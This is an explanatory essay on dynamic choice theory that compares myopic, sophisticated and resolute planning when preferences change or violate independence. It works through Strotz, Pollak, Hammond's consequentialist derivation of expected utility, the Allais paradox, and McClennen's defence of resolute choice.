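# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice in dynamic decision problems

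## Planning when you know your preferences will change

Dynamic choice is the branch of decision theory about sequences of decisions. Ordinary decision theory covers what an agent should choose at a single moment, given what she believes and wants. When her decisions are spread over time, she may make a plan, learn nothing unexpected, make no mistake, and still want something else when the time comes to act. Economists have modelled this since the 1950s, at first to understand saving and spending. Philosophers later asked how a rational agent should plan when she can foresee that her preferences will change.

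The literature offers three main rules. A myopic (or naive) agent starts on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and picks the best plan among those she will carry out. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and keeps to it, even when she would otherwise prefer to depart from it.

### A saver, an addict and Ulysses

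Suppose a saver has some money at date 0. She can lock it into an account that pays 9 at date 2, or keep it free and choose at date 1 between taking 6 immediately and waiting for 10 at date 2. She knows all this for certain. Each figure measures what the payment is worth to her on the day she receives it. Before that day, she values the payment at half that figure, however long she has to wait.

Theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, which shows choices and chance events in order and ends in outcomes. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* follows the usual conventions, with squares for choice nodes, where the agent decides, and circles for chance nodes, where chance determines what happens next. A plan states what the agent will do at every choice node she may reach. The saver's tree has two choice nodes and no chance nodes, so she has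 three plans.

| Plan | Worth at date 0 | Worth at date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the money away, get 9 at date 2 | 4.5 | no longer open |
| Stay free, take 6 at date 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Stay free, wait for 10 at date 2 | 5 | 5 |

The highest value in the first column is the 5 in the bottom row, so the myopic saver keeps her money free. At date 1 the 6 is immediate, so she no longer halves it, but she still halves the 10 because it is in the future. She takes the 6, the outcome she ranked last at the start.

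The sophisticated saver uses backward reasoning, which means settling the last choice first and working back to the present. She predicts that if she stays free, she will take the 6 at date 1, which is worth 3 to her today. Locking the money away would get her 9, which is worth 4.5 to her today, so she locks it away. A resolute saver would stay free, turn down the 6 at date 1, and get 10.

The saver has a simple form of what O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, call present-biased preferences. They give the present a weight of 1 and a moment t periods away a weight of βδᵗ, where δ is the ordinary long-run discount factor and β, if below 1, further discounts everything after the present. The saver has β = ½ and δ = 1. In the paper's example, nearly everyone would choose in February to do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1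 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off.

Preferences can also change for reasons other than the passage of time. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a potential addict, whose case Lotito presents as a decision tree. The agent would most like to take a drug while it is harmless and then stop, but she would rather abstain than become addicted. Taking the drug changes her, and at the second node she prefers to continue. A myopic agent therefore becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one never starts. The outcomes match the saver's, with stopping in time as the 10, abstaining as the 9 and addiction as the 6. The addict's preferences change because of her own earlier choice, whereas the saver's change simply because a day passes. Hammond argued that this difference does not affect the structure of the problem, which depends only on the preference reversal.

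Ulysses faces the same problem in the decision theory entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail on to Ithaca, but he predicts that once he hears them he will stay on their island for good, which he now regards as the worst result. As a sophisticated chooser, he therefore has his crew tie him to the mast and gets home with some humiliation, an outcome worth 9 to him.

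Hammond's abstract, on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, describes both the myopic and the sophisticated rule as likely to be "incoherent" when tastes change, meaning that the agent's choices will not correspond to any preference relation. For example, the sophisticated saver picks the 10 when she makes a single binding choice among the same three payments at date 0, but picks the 9 when the choice is spread over two dates.

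### Strotz's model

The formal study of such agents starts with the economist Robert Strotz. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock to use up between date 0 and date T. Write C(t) for her consumption at time t. When the present date is τ, she ranks whole paths of consumption by

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is instantaneous utility, the satisfaction she gets at time t. The discount function λ is the weight she puts on that satisfaction. It depends only on t − τ, the distance from the present, and λ(0) = 1. Because t also appears inside u, her satisfaction can depend on the date, so she may enjoy champagne more on her birthday. As time passes, only λ shifts, moving forward with the present.

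Will she stick to the plan that is best at date 0? Strotz's answer takes a few steps.

1. At date 0 the best plan makes λ(t) times the marginal utility of consumption equal at all dates. If it were higher at one date than at another, she could gain by shifting a little consumption there.
2. At a later date τ she solves the problem again with the stock she has left. The condition has the same form, but the weight on date t is now λ(t − τ).
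3. The old plan meets the new condition only if the old and new weights on the remaining dates are proportional to each other, so that any two future dates keep the same relative importance as they draw near.
4. For that to hold at every τ, λ must fall by the same percentage per unit of time at every distance. Only the exponential function λ(t) = kᵗ does so.

Strotz called exponential discounting the "harmony case". Under any other discount function that depends only on how far away a date is, a consumer who replans will abandon her earlier plan, even when all her expectations have come true.

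The saver gives weights of 1, ½ and ½ to payoffs that are zero, one and two dates away. At date 0 she therefore weights dates 1 and 2 equally, but at date 1 she gives date 1 twice the weight of date 2. Suppose her weights were instead exponential, at 1, ½ and ¼. At date 0 the 6 would be worth 3, the 10 would be worth 2.5 and the locked 9 would be worth 2.25. She would plan to take the 6 and would do so at date 1. She would be more impatient than before but would still keep her plan, so impatience alone does not make choices inconsistent. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, notes that exponential discounting is the only consistent form among discount functions that depend only on how far away a payoff is. An agent whose relative weights are fixed to calendar dates, whatever the present date, will also keep her plans.

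Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that upbringing teaches them to behave as if they discounted exponentially. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as shops that sold on credit with nothing to pay for two months. Later experiments support the first claim better than the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) entry cites psychological work in which humans and other animals prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller, earlier one as it comes close.

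### Two remedies

Strotz describes two options for a consumer who notices that she keeps breaking her plans. One is to precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Ulysses removes an option, and so does the saver who locks her money away. A penalty would serve the saver better, if she could arrange one. Suppose her money stayed accessible but she owed a charge of 2 on any withdrawal at date 1. Taking the 6 would then be worth 4 to her, while waiting would be worth 5, so she would wait, collect the 10 and never pay the charge.

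Strotz saw precommitment in insurance policies, in Christmas clubs with poor rates of return, and in his own choice to draw his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people did not precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities. People will pay to bind themselves, but they will also pay to keep their options open, and a binding device takes options away. If the saver thought she might fall ill and need the money at date 1, she would find the lock much less attractive.

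O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that demand for commitment is also limited because only sophisticated agents want to be bound. A naive saver expects to wait for the 10 anyway and sees no reason to give up 1 for a lock. By that reasoning, Christmas clubs are evidence that some people foresee their own lapses. But O'Donoghue and Rabin also cite smokers who repeatedly predict that they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow, and conclude that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

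When an agent has no way to commit herself in advance, she can use Strotz's second remedy, which he called consistent planning and later writers call sophisticated choice. It means finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". To find this plan, Strotz proposed replacing the true discount function with the exponential one that falls at the same rate at distance zero, then maximising as usual. He reasoned that the agent only ever controls the present instant, so only the present discount rate can matter to her, and that she will not revise an exponential plan.

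### Pollak's correction

Strotz's recipe is wrong, as the economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968. Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* retraces his argument. Pollak kept the true discount function and supposed that the agent reconsiders her plan at a finite number of dates. He started with the last date and found the path she will then like best for every amount of stock she might have left. He then went back one date and found the best path among those that continue in the way just worked out, and repeated this step until date 0. Finally, he let the gaps between the dates shrink toward zero. When utility is the logarithm of consumption, the resulting path is the same as a myopic agent's and differs from the one Strotz's recipe gives.

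Suppose the saver has 120 units to spend over dates 0, 1 and 2, with logarithmic utility and her usual weights. Because her utility is logarithmic, she divides the units in proportion to the weights.

- The myopic saver spends 60 and plans 30 and 30. At date 1 she has 60 left, now weights the two remaining dates 1 and ½, and spends 40 and then 20.
- The sophisticated saver knows that at date 1 she will spend two thirds of whatever she has left. With logarithms a fixed fraction only adds a constant to utility, so this knowledge does not alter the gain from leaving one more unit. She also spends 60, 40 and 20.
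- The nearest three-date counterpart of Strotz's recipe uses the weights 1, ½, ¼ and gives about 69, 34 and 17. She would carry this plan out too. But by her true preferences at date 0 it is worse than 60, 40 and 20, which she would equally carry out.

Encarnacion reports that Strotz apparently accepted Pollak's criticism, but Encarnacion did not entirely accept it himself. He objected that Pollak's procedure assumes constraints on later decisions, which is in effect precommitment. The objection seems to confuse predicting a choice with restricting it. Pollak's agent ignores the continuations she would later reject, but nobody stops her from choosing them. *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (Marín-Solano and Navas, 2009) treats Pollak's solution as the right one, and Tyson describes Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated agent as defective. A more lasting doubt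 is whether Pollak's limiting path always exists. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows that consistent planning may not be well defined when the agent has infinitely many options, and supplies an approximation for such cases.

In the logarithmic case, someone with fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three dates would also choose to spend 60, 40 and 20, and she would never revise her plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits the general result to Donaldson and Selden, who proved in 1981 that an unchanging utility function can account for the plan that the myopic and sophisticated savers share. An observer who saw only the spending therefore could not distinguish between the myopic saver, the sophisticated saver and a person whose tastes never change.

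*Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper 2024) compares the two agents' saving under the utility function u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means a stronger wish to keep consumption even over time and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. Whatever the discount function, the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as the naive one if and only if θ ≥ 1. A present-biased agent who understands her bias may therefore save less than one who doesn't. She knows that her later selves will divide the money badly by her lights, which gives her a reason to spend now, because saving does her less good, and a reason to save more, because the neglected later dates will be poorer. These two effects cancel at θ = 1. With the saver's 120 units and θ = ½, the naive agent spends 80 at date 0 and the sophisticated one about 83; with θ = 2,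 they spend roughly 49.7 and 49.3. The result depends on consumption being proportional to wealth, and Groneck and colleagues find that it fails once they add risky wages or limits on borrowing.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when rewards are immediate and no commitment is possible, foresight can even leave a sophisticated agent worse off than a naive one. Suppose the saver has no lock, and the 10 will grow to 18 if she leaves it until date 3. At date 1 the naive saver passes up the 6 because she expects to wait for the 18, which is worth 9 to her now. At date 2 she gives in and takes the 10. The sophisticated saver foresees that she would do the same. At date 1 that 10 is worth only 5 to her, so she takes the 6 immediately.

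### Whose preferences count?

Saying that the saver does badly with 6 and well with 10 judges the outcomes by the saver's preferences at date 0. Strotz doubted that anyone was entitled to favour those preferences. He wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that weighing one date's wishes against another's raises the familiar difficulties of comparing different people. He imagined a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over, with his own favourites in the family. The question is whether the current head of the family should be allowed to restrict the choices of the next.

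Strotz thought the ethical question unanswered and perhaps unanswerable, but he suggested that a person can judge fairly between two dates when both are some way off. Mr Smith in the mid-1950s is as well placed as anyone to weigh the Mr Smith of 1960 against the Mr Smith of 1970, so the law might let him bind himself, provided the binding starts a couple of years later. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly adopt a "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now wish about her future conduct. By this standard, the saver at date 0 can judge fairly between dates 1 and 2, since she weights them equally.

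Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, try to compare plans without treating any one self's preferences as authoritative. They find that when a consumer has hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and flatter later, every self prefers the original lifetime plan to the path she actually follows. This is probably because each self enjoys only its own indulgence and disapproves of all the later ones. If so, the case for the original plan is strongest when a life contains many small lapses. It does not carry over to the saver, who lapses only once. At date 1 she prefers 6 now to 10 later, and there is no later lapse to make her wish she had kept to the plan.

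## Hammond's argument from consistent choice to expected utility

The saver and the addict abandon their plans because their preferences change. An agent with stable preferences can also abandon her plan when it involves risk. After a chance event, what remains of a plan is a different gamble from the whole plan, so a fixed ranking of gambles may favour one plan before the event and another after it.

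This cannot happen to an agent who maximises expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the gamble with the highest total. The theory's most disputed assumption is the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, not change which of the two the agent prefers. In 1988 Peter Hammond, who had described the potential addict twelve years earlier, argued that the axiom need not simply be assumed, and derived it from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees.

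### Three conditions on behaviour

Hammond does not begin with preferences. He begins with a rule that names the acceptable options at every choice node. The rule may name several options, but it must always name at least one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, places three conditions on it:

- The rule covers every logically possible finite decision tree, however hypothetical.
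- The rule is consistent in subtrees. Whatever remains of a tree from some node onwards is itself a tree, and the rule must name the same options there as it names at that node in the larger tree.
- The rule is consequentialist. If two trees make the same outcomes available, or the same gambles over outcomes, it must lead to the same ones in both, whatever shape the trees have.

Hammond calls subtree consistency "almost tautological", because an agent who has reached a node faces only what remains of the tree. The condition applies to her actual choices, not her earlier plans. Hammond points out in *Rationality in Economics* that even the naive addict satisfies it, since she continues with the drug at the second node whether one treats that node as part of the larger tree or as a separate problem. But she and the sophisticated addict both violate consequentialism, because in a single binding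 choice each would take the drug and stop in time.

Hammond compares consequentialism to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's assumption that it makes no difference whether a player in a game chooses her moves one by one or gives an umpire a complete plan to carry out.

### From choices to a ranking

In trees without chance nodes, the conditions already imply that the agent acts on a ranking. Suppose a is acceptable under the rule from a menu that also contains b. The same choice can be offered in two stages, where the agent first either takes one of the other items or moves on to a second node with only a and b. The available outcomes are the same, so a must still be acceptable. She can get a only by picking it at the second node, so a is acceptable there, and therefore also in a straight choice between a and b. If b is acceptable in that choice too, it is another possible result of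 the two-stage tree, so b is also acceptable from the whole menu.

The agent's choices between pairs therefore determine all her other choices, and they are transitive. Suppose she accepts a against b, and b against c. When all three are available, she must accept at least one. If she accepts c, she also accepts b, and if she accepts b, she also accepts a. So she accepts a from the three, and hence a against c. She therefore behaves as if she had a complete and transitive ranking.

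The words "as if" matter to an objection raised by a reader of *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose summary of the 1988 theorems Hammond called very good. The reader argued that a complete ranking may represent someone's behaviour without showing that she ought to have complete preferences while she is still comparing her options.

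### The derivation of independence

Suppose chance leads with probability 1 − α to a fixed gamble C, and with probability α to a node where the agent picks gamble A or gamble B. She faces the overall gamble αA + (1 − α)C if she plans on A, and αB + (1 − α)C if she plans on B.

1. Suppose she likes A at least as much as B, so that the rule accepts A in a straight choice between them.
2. The subtree that starts at her node offers exactly A and B. By consequentialism, the rule accepts A in that subtree.
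3. By subtree consistency, it also accepts A at the same node of the full tree. The mixture αA + (1 − α)C is therefore an acceptable result of the full tree.
4. A single choice between the two mixtures offers the same gambles as the full tree. By consequentialism, the rule accepts αA + (1 − α)C there too.
5. The steps also run backwards. If the rule accepts αA + (1 − α)C in the single choice, it accepts it in the tree, where the agent can get it only by picking A. So the rule accepts A at the node, and in a straight choice against B.

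The agent therefore likes A at least as much as B exactly when she likes αA + (1 − α)C at least as much as αB + (1 − α)C, which is the independence axiom.

The proof requires α > 0. If α were zero, both mixtures would be C, the rule would accept both, and step 5 would make the agent indifferent between any A and any B. Hammond regards that conclusion as absurd and avoids it by removing branches with zero probability.

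Conversely, any ranking that obeys independence produces behaviour that meets all three conditions. The conditions place no further limit on what the agent wants, and Hammond concedes that someone who maximises a very unreasonable ranking can still meet them.

Independence alone does not give expected utility. Imagine an agent who always picks the option with the lowest risk of death and considers money only to break ties. She obeys independence, but no single utility scale can describe her, because no sum of money makes up for any extra risk. Hammond excludes her with a fourth condition, continuity. Roughly, an option that stays acceptable while the probabilities move towards some value must still be acceptable when they reach it. She violates this because she would refuse $10 if taking it raised her risk of death however slightly, but would accept it if the risk were the same either way.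 An agent who meets all four conditions must maximise expected utility.

Such an agent makes the same choices under the myopic, sophisticated and resolute rules, because she ranks the same plan highest at the start and at every node she reaches.

### The Allais choices in two stages

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which people often violate independence. The version in Lotito's review uses these options:

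| Option | 89 chances in 100 | 10 chances in 100 | 1 chance in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Second choice, safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The most common answers are the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Within each choice, the two options differ only in the last two columns, which make up 11 chances in 100. In those columns, the safe option gives $1 million for certain, and the risky option gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other 89 chances give the same outcome under both options, so by independence they should not affect the answer. An agent who obeys independence picks the safe option twice or the risky option twice, unless she is indifferent both times.

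Lotito credits the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with recasting the problem in two stages in 1968. With probability 0.89 the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.11 she reaches a node where she chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At the outset, planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the sure sum gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. This is the second Allais choice, so she plans to gamble. But if she reaches the node and would prefer the sure $1 million in a straight choice between the two options, she takes it. She then abandons her plan even though she has learned nothing unexpected.

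The two Allais answers do not by themselves determine whether she prefers the sure million or the gamble in a straight choice. But if she prefers the gamble, she has the same problem in a tree whose 0.89 branch pays $1 million instead of nothing. At the outset she faces the first Allais choice and plans to take the sure million, but at the node she switches to the gamble. Only someone indifferent between the two has no positive reason to break her plan in either tree.

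### What the inconsistency costs

Suppose the agent prefers the sure million at the node and has told a broker to take it if she reaches the node. Before the chance event, she would rather gamble, and if she is myopic she pays the broker $1,000 to change the instruction. With probability 0.89 she then gets nothing and is $1,000 down. With probability 0.11 she reaches the node, pays another $1,000 to change the instruction back, and ends up with $998,000. In both cases she would have done better to keep the original instruction. The same happens with any fees small enough that she still thinks each change worthwhile. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld regard independence as necessary to prevent a form of this loss, known as a Dutch book, in sequential problems.

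The broker can do this only once per tree, because nobody can restore the original odds after the chance event. Hammond gives little weight to such schemes. He discusses an older version, aimed at people with cyclic preferences, and objects that the victim may lose a small sum several times without ever going bankrupt.

His own example uses an outside option. Before the chance event, the agent can instead take a ticket with an 11% chance of $1.2 million, which she ranks below a 10% chance of $5 million. The myopic agent turns the ticket down, intending to gamble. But if she reaches the node, she takes the sure million, so overall she has an 11% chance of $1 million, which is worse than the ticket she refused.

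The sophisticated agent foresees that she would take the sure million. She pays the broker nothing and accepts the ticket, but she misses the 10% chance of $5 million, which she ranks higher. She would pay someone to bind her to the gamble. An expected utility maximiser who ranked that chance highest would get it without paying anyone, because she would still want the gamble when she reached the node.

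### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) denies that an agent who violates independence must behave in these ways. On his account, a risk she has run still matters to her after it has passed. At the node in the Allais tree, she still takes account of the 0.89 chance of nothing, so she compares a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, just as she did at the start. She therefore takes the gamble as planned and pays the broker no second fee.

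Machina objects that telling an agent to treat a node as a fresh problem presupposes separability, the view that she should choose there as if the rest of the tree had never existed. Anyone who accepts separability has nearly accepted independence already. His target is "consequentialism", by which he means ignoring the past at a node. That is closer to Hammond's subtree consistency than to Hammond's consequentialism.

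The charge looks correct as a point about the logic. Subtree consistency is harmless on its own, but step 2 of the derivation uses consequentialism to treat the agent's position at the node as a straight choice between A and B, which removes the history leading to that node. McClennen (1990), in *Consequentialist constructions*, likewise reads Hammond's framework as close to one that includes separability as an explicit condition. The handbook chapter *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* derives separability directly from consequentialism applied to subtrees as well as whole trees.

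Hammond replies that if the past matters, it belongs in the description of the outcomes. Getting nothing after passing up a sure million may be worse than getting nothing in a long shot. If so, the word "nothing" in the table stands for two different outcomes, and the common Allais answers do not violate independence. He treats resolutions the same way. If it matters that the agent made one, the outcomes should record whether she kept it.

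Hammond admits that, taken this far, consequentialism is a tautology until someone specifies what counts as an outcome, and he would rather argue about that than about the principle. But the reply also helps his opponents, because Machina's agent can include the risks she has borne in her outcomes, and the theorem then gives no reason to criticise her. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the condition that the rule must cover every tree. Some of those trees would have to offer "nothing, after passing up a sure million" where there was never a sure million to pass up. He accepts hypothetical trees, but a tree like this seems to contradict itself.

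Hammond makes a more modest claim in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*. He says that his arguments "do not really justify" the standard theory, but show that its critics need an account of how to choose in sequential as well as one-off problems. Machina's proposal is such an account.

### Seidenfeld's test

Hammond's conditions imply both a complete ranking and independence. In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (1988), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compares theories that drop independence with theories that drop the ranking. According to the *Editors' Note* to the exchange that followed in *Economics and Philosophy*, he argued that giving up independence leads to incoherent sequences of choices, while Isaac Levi's way of giving up the ranking does not. McClennen preferred to give up independence, and Hammond opposed giving up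 either.

Seidenfeld's test replaces an option at a choice node with another that the agent likes equally, which should not affect whether her overall plan is acceptable. Suppose the Allais agent, at the node, is indifferent between the 10/11 gamble and $900,000. At the start she can take a ticket with an 11% chance of $950,000, or enter a tree that gives her an 11% chance of reaching the gamble. She enters, because that gives her a 10% chance of $5 million overall. If the $900,000 replaces the gamble, entering gives her an 11% chance of $900,000, so she takes the ticket. She therefore fails the test, which an expected utility maximiser would pass.

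A critic of independence can answer that two things may be equally good at the node without being equally good as parts of a larger gamble, so the test begs the question. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the substitution principle to meet this objection. Rabinowicz called the proof invalid, and Seidenfeld replied that it applies only to agents whose preferences stay stable throughout. The dispute, which Rabinowicz (2000) continues, then turned to what "stable" means. A similar question arises about Machina's agent, whose ranking of whole gambles never changes but whose choice at a node depends on what came before.

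Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, finds Seidenfeld's argument more persuasive than its critics had allowed. She thinks the key issue is how to model an agent's future choice between branches the agent regards as equally good. She also rejects Hammond's argument as it stands and proposes a substitute based on sure losses over time, though she notes that some theorists deny that such losses matter.

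Hammond argues against giving up the ranking with the example of a two-person society that prefers one outcome to another only when both people do. It prefers a to c and b to d, and cannot compare any other pair. At the first node it chooses between a branch with a and d and a branch with b and c. Suppose it takes the first branch, intending to get a. It then has no reason to reject d, because b, the only outcome it prefers to d, is no longer available. To avoid ending up with d, it has to remember that it passed up b. Hammond objects that it may then have to remember even earlier options, in which case the tree no longer describes the whole problem.

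### Avoiding predictable regret

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilds the argument around mistakes an agent could have foreseen. He starts from a story that the statistician Leonard Savage told in 1954, after finding that his own answers to Allais violated independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, raising the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small. Then he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, and realizes he was about to make an error.

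In the new version, Hammond takes the agent's preferences between pairs of gambles as given, with a separate set of preferences for each event that might occur. He calls these preferences "prerational" if some rule for behaving in every finite tree would always avoid regrettable results, judged at each node by what is still available there. He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and obey both independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. Expected utility again requires continuity, and further assumptions when the probabilities are the agent's own.

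Hammond does not treat every kind of regret as a sign of a mistake. Losing a sensible bet is bad luck. If the agent expects to feel regret as an emotion, that feeling is part of the outcome. Hammond also sets aside results that nobody could have predicted because the agent's tree was too simple. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (Hammond, 2026) takes up this last case, with trees that grow in ways the agent cannot fully model in advance.

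Hammond contrasts his approach with that of the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational if the agent would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. By this standard, someone who studies the Allais problem and keeps her answers may be rational. Machina's agent could likewise defend taking the gamble at the node. Her choice is still regrettable under Hammond's definition, because she would take the sure million if she faced the two options on their own.

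## McClennen's resolute choice and its critics

The main defence of resolute choice is the philosopher Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In it, he proposes resolute choice for agents like the one in the two-stage Allais tree, whose preferences stay the same but violate independence. In the chapter *Connections* (1990), McClennen describes resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", how to keep such an agent dynamically consistent. He and others later applied resolute choice to people who face temptation.

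### Three conditions

McClennen sets out three conditions that each seem reasonable for someone who plans ahead:

- Dynamic consistency: at each node the agent accepts exactly what remains of the plans she accepted at the start, unless she has learned something unforeseen or made an error.
- Separability, which Machina rejects: she treats each node as the start of a fresh tree.
- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, or "coincidence" for short: she accepts the same plans whether she will carry them out step by step or must settle everything now in a single binding choice.

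An agent whose preferences reverse cannot satisfy all three conditions. The coincidence condition requires the saver to plan to wait for the 10, because she would pick it in a binding choice at date 0. Separability requires her to take the 6 at date 1, which breaks her plan and so violates dynamic consistency. Each rule avoids the contradiction by giving up a different condition.

| Rule | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Coincidence | What the saver gets |
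|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | gives up | keeps | keeps | 6 |
| Sophisticated | keeps | keeps | gives up | 9 |
| Resolute | keeps | gives up | keeps | 10 |

Coincidence concerns the plans an agent accepts, not the outcome she reaches. The myopic saver therefore satisfies it, even though she ends up with the 6 and so violates Hammond's consequentialism.

### The pragmatic argument

McClennen argues that the agent loses least by giving up separability. Lotito sets out McClennen's example, which uses choices from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but she prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

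At the first node she can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise, or she can enter a draw. In the draw, she gets nothing with probability 0.66, and with probability 0.34 she reaches a second node, where she chooses between a sure $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. At the start she most prefers the plan of entering the draw and then taking the gamble at the second node, which gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall.

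- The myopic agent enters the draw, but takes the sure $2,400 if she reaches the second node. Overall she has a 34% chance of $2,400, which is the ticket with a dollar missing from each payoff.
- The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the ticket.
- The resolute agent enters the draw and gambles at the second node, as she planned.

The myopic agent's loss does not depend on her attitude to risk, since anyone who likes money prefers the ticket to what she gets. The sophisticated agent avoids that loss but misses the prospect she ranked highest, as with the ticket in Hammond's example. She would also pay to make her whole choice before the draw, when she knows less. Machina counts this aversion to free information against the sophisticated rule. Lotito adds examples by the economists Grout and Dardanoni in which an agent with foresight ends up with an outcome that is worse, judged from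 every node, than the one she would have reached myopically. A resolute agent who can keep to her plan avoids all of these problems.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

This argument uses the agent's initial preferences to rank the outcomes. McClennen also gives an argument that does not favour the earlier self. He holds that resoluteness has an advantage when its outcome is at least as good as the sophisticated agent's by the agent's preferences at every node, and better by those at some nodes. The agent's earlier and later selves can then both gain by cooperating, as two people might.

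Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, tests this with the example of a worker on a coffee break. At the start, the worker prefers watching one episode of a TV show to watching none, and none to two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one, but still prefers one to none. Her original ranking returns once the break is over. A sophisticated worker watches none, because she foresees that after one episode she would watch a second. A resolute worker watches one and stops, an outcome that she prefers at every stage to watching none.

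The saver's preferences have the same pattern. At date 1 she values the 10 at 5 and the locked 9 at 4.5, so both her selves prefer the resolute outcome to the sophisticated one. But her later self prefers the 6 to both. Cooperating makes that self better off only compared with the lock, which is no longer available at date 1.

Even that gain disappears if the locked account pays its 9 at date 1 instead of date 2. The account is still worth 4.5 at date 0, so the sophisticated saver still uses it. At date 1, however, the 9 is worth 9, while waiting for the 10 is worth only 5. The resolute saver's later self would therefore rather have had the locked account, so she has no gain to reciprocate by keeping to the plan.

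McClennen's own tree raises the same difficulty if a single random draw settles both the ticket's payoff and whether the agent reaches the second node. If she reaches that node, the ticket would have paid her $2,401, which she prefers to the gamble. If she loses the draw, it would have paid her $1 instead of nothing. If she judges each position afresh, she would therefore rather have had the ticket in both. The cooperation argument works here only if her later preferences already take account of how the whole gamble looked at the start.

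Thoma rejects the comparison between resolute choice and cooperation, even where both the earlier and the later self gain. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. The later self is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field and expects help in return. If the selves are one agent, that agent has changed her mind, and keeping the plan is like helping a neighbour who no longer wants help. McClennen needs the selves to be united enough for the later one to regard the resolution as her own, but separate enough for the earlier one's preferences to keep their force.

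A defender could answer that people regard their promises as their own long after they have stopped wanting to keep them. But a promise usually has a recipient who still wants it kept, whereas at date 1 nobody still wants the saver to wait.

### Willpower or a different preference?

A resolute agent who keeps to her plan at the node may be able to bind herself by deciding, and so carry out the plan even though she would still prefer to depart from it. Or her preferences may take account of the plan, so that she prefers to continue even though she would choose differently in a fresh problem. Lotito's account contains both ideas. She describes the resolute agent as making a choice she "disprefers", but also treats her as essentially the same as Machina's agent, who gambles at the node because she still counts the risk she has run.

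Isaac Levi and other critics see a dilemma for resolute choice. Steele and Stefánsson, in the decision theory entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt that an agent can choose against her all-things-considered preferences without defying the notion of preference. If she values keeping her commitments, the outcomes should record this, as Hammond said of resolutions, and she does what she prefers when she keeps to the plan. If her earlier decision stops her from departing from the plan, the later node is not a free choice, and the decision tree should not show it as one. In either case, the sophisticated rule is enough.

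Someone who thinks that preferences can depend on plans can accept most of this. The agent needs no new rule for acting on her preferences, but those preferences still violate separability, which is all McClennen needs to resist Hammond's argument for independence. But a saver who has stopped caring about her plan by date 1 can then no longer get any advice from resolute choice.

The willpower view is harder to defend. Suppose a worker longs to watch another episode but goes back to her desk. She acts against a preference in one sense, but if she thinks going back is better on balance, she follows her preference in Steele and Stefánsson's sense. If she thinks going back is worse on balance but her decision makes her go back anyway, she has in effect precommitted without a device.

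Rabinowicz proposes an intermediate rule, "wise choice", which, as Verbeek notes in *Justifying Rational Choice*, gives up both separability and coincidence. A wise agent may let her plan influence what she later prefers, but she starts only plans she will have no reason to abandon. She gambles in McClennen's tree if her plan will lead her to prefer following it at the second node, and takes the ticket if it will not. This avoids the dilemma, because she never has to act against her preferences. Under this rule, two agents with the same initial preferences may rightly choose different plans.

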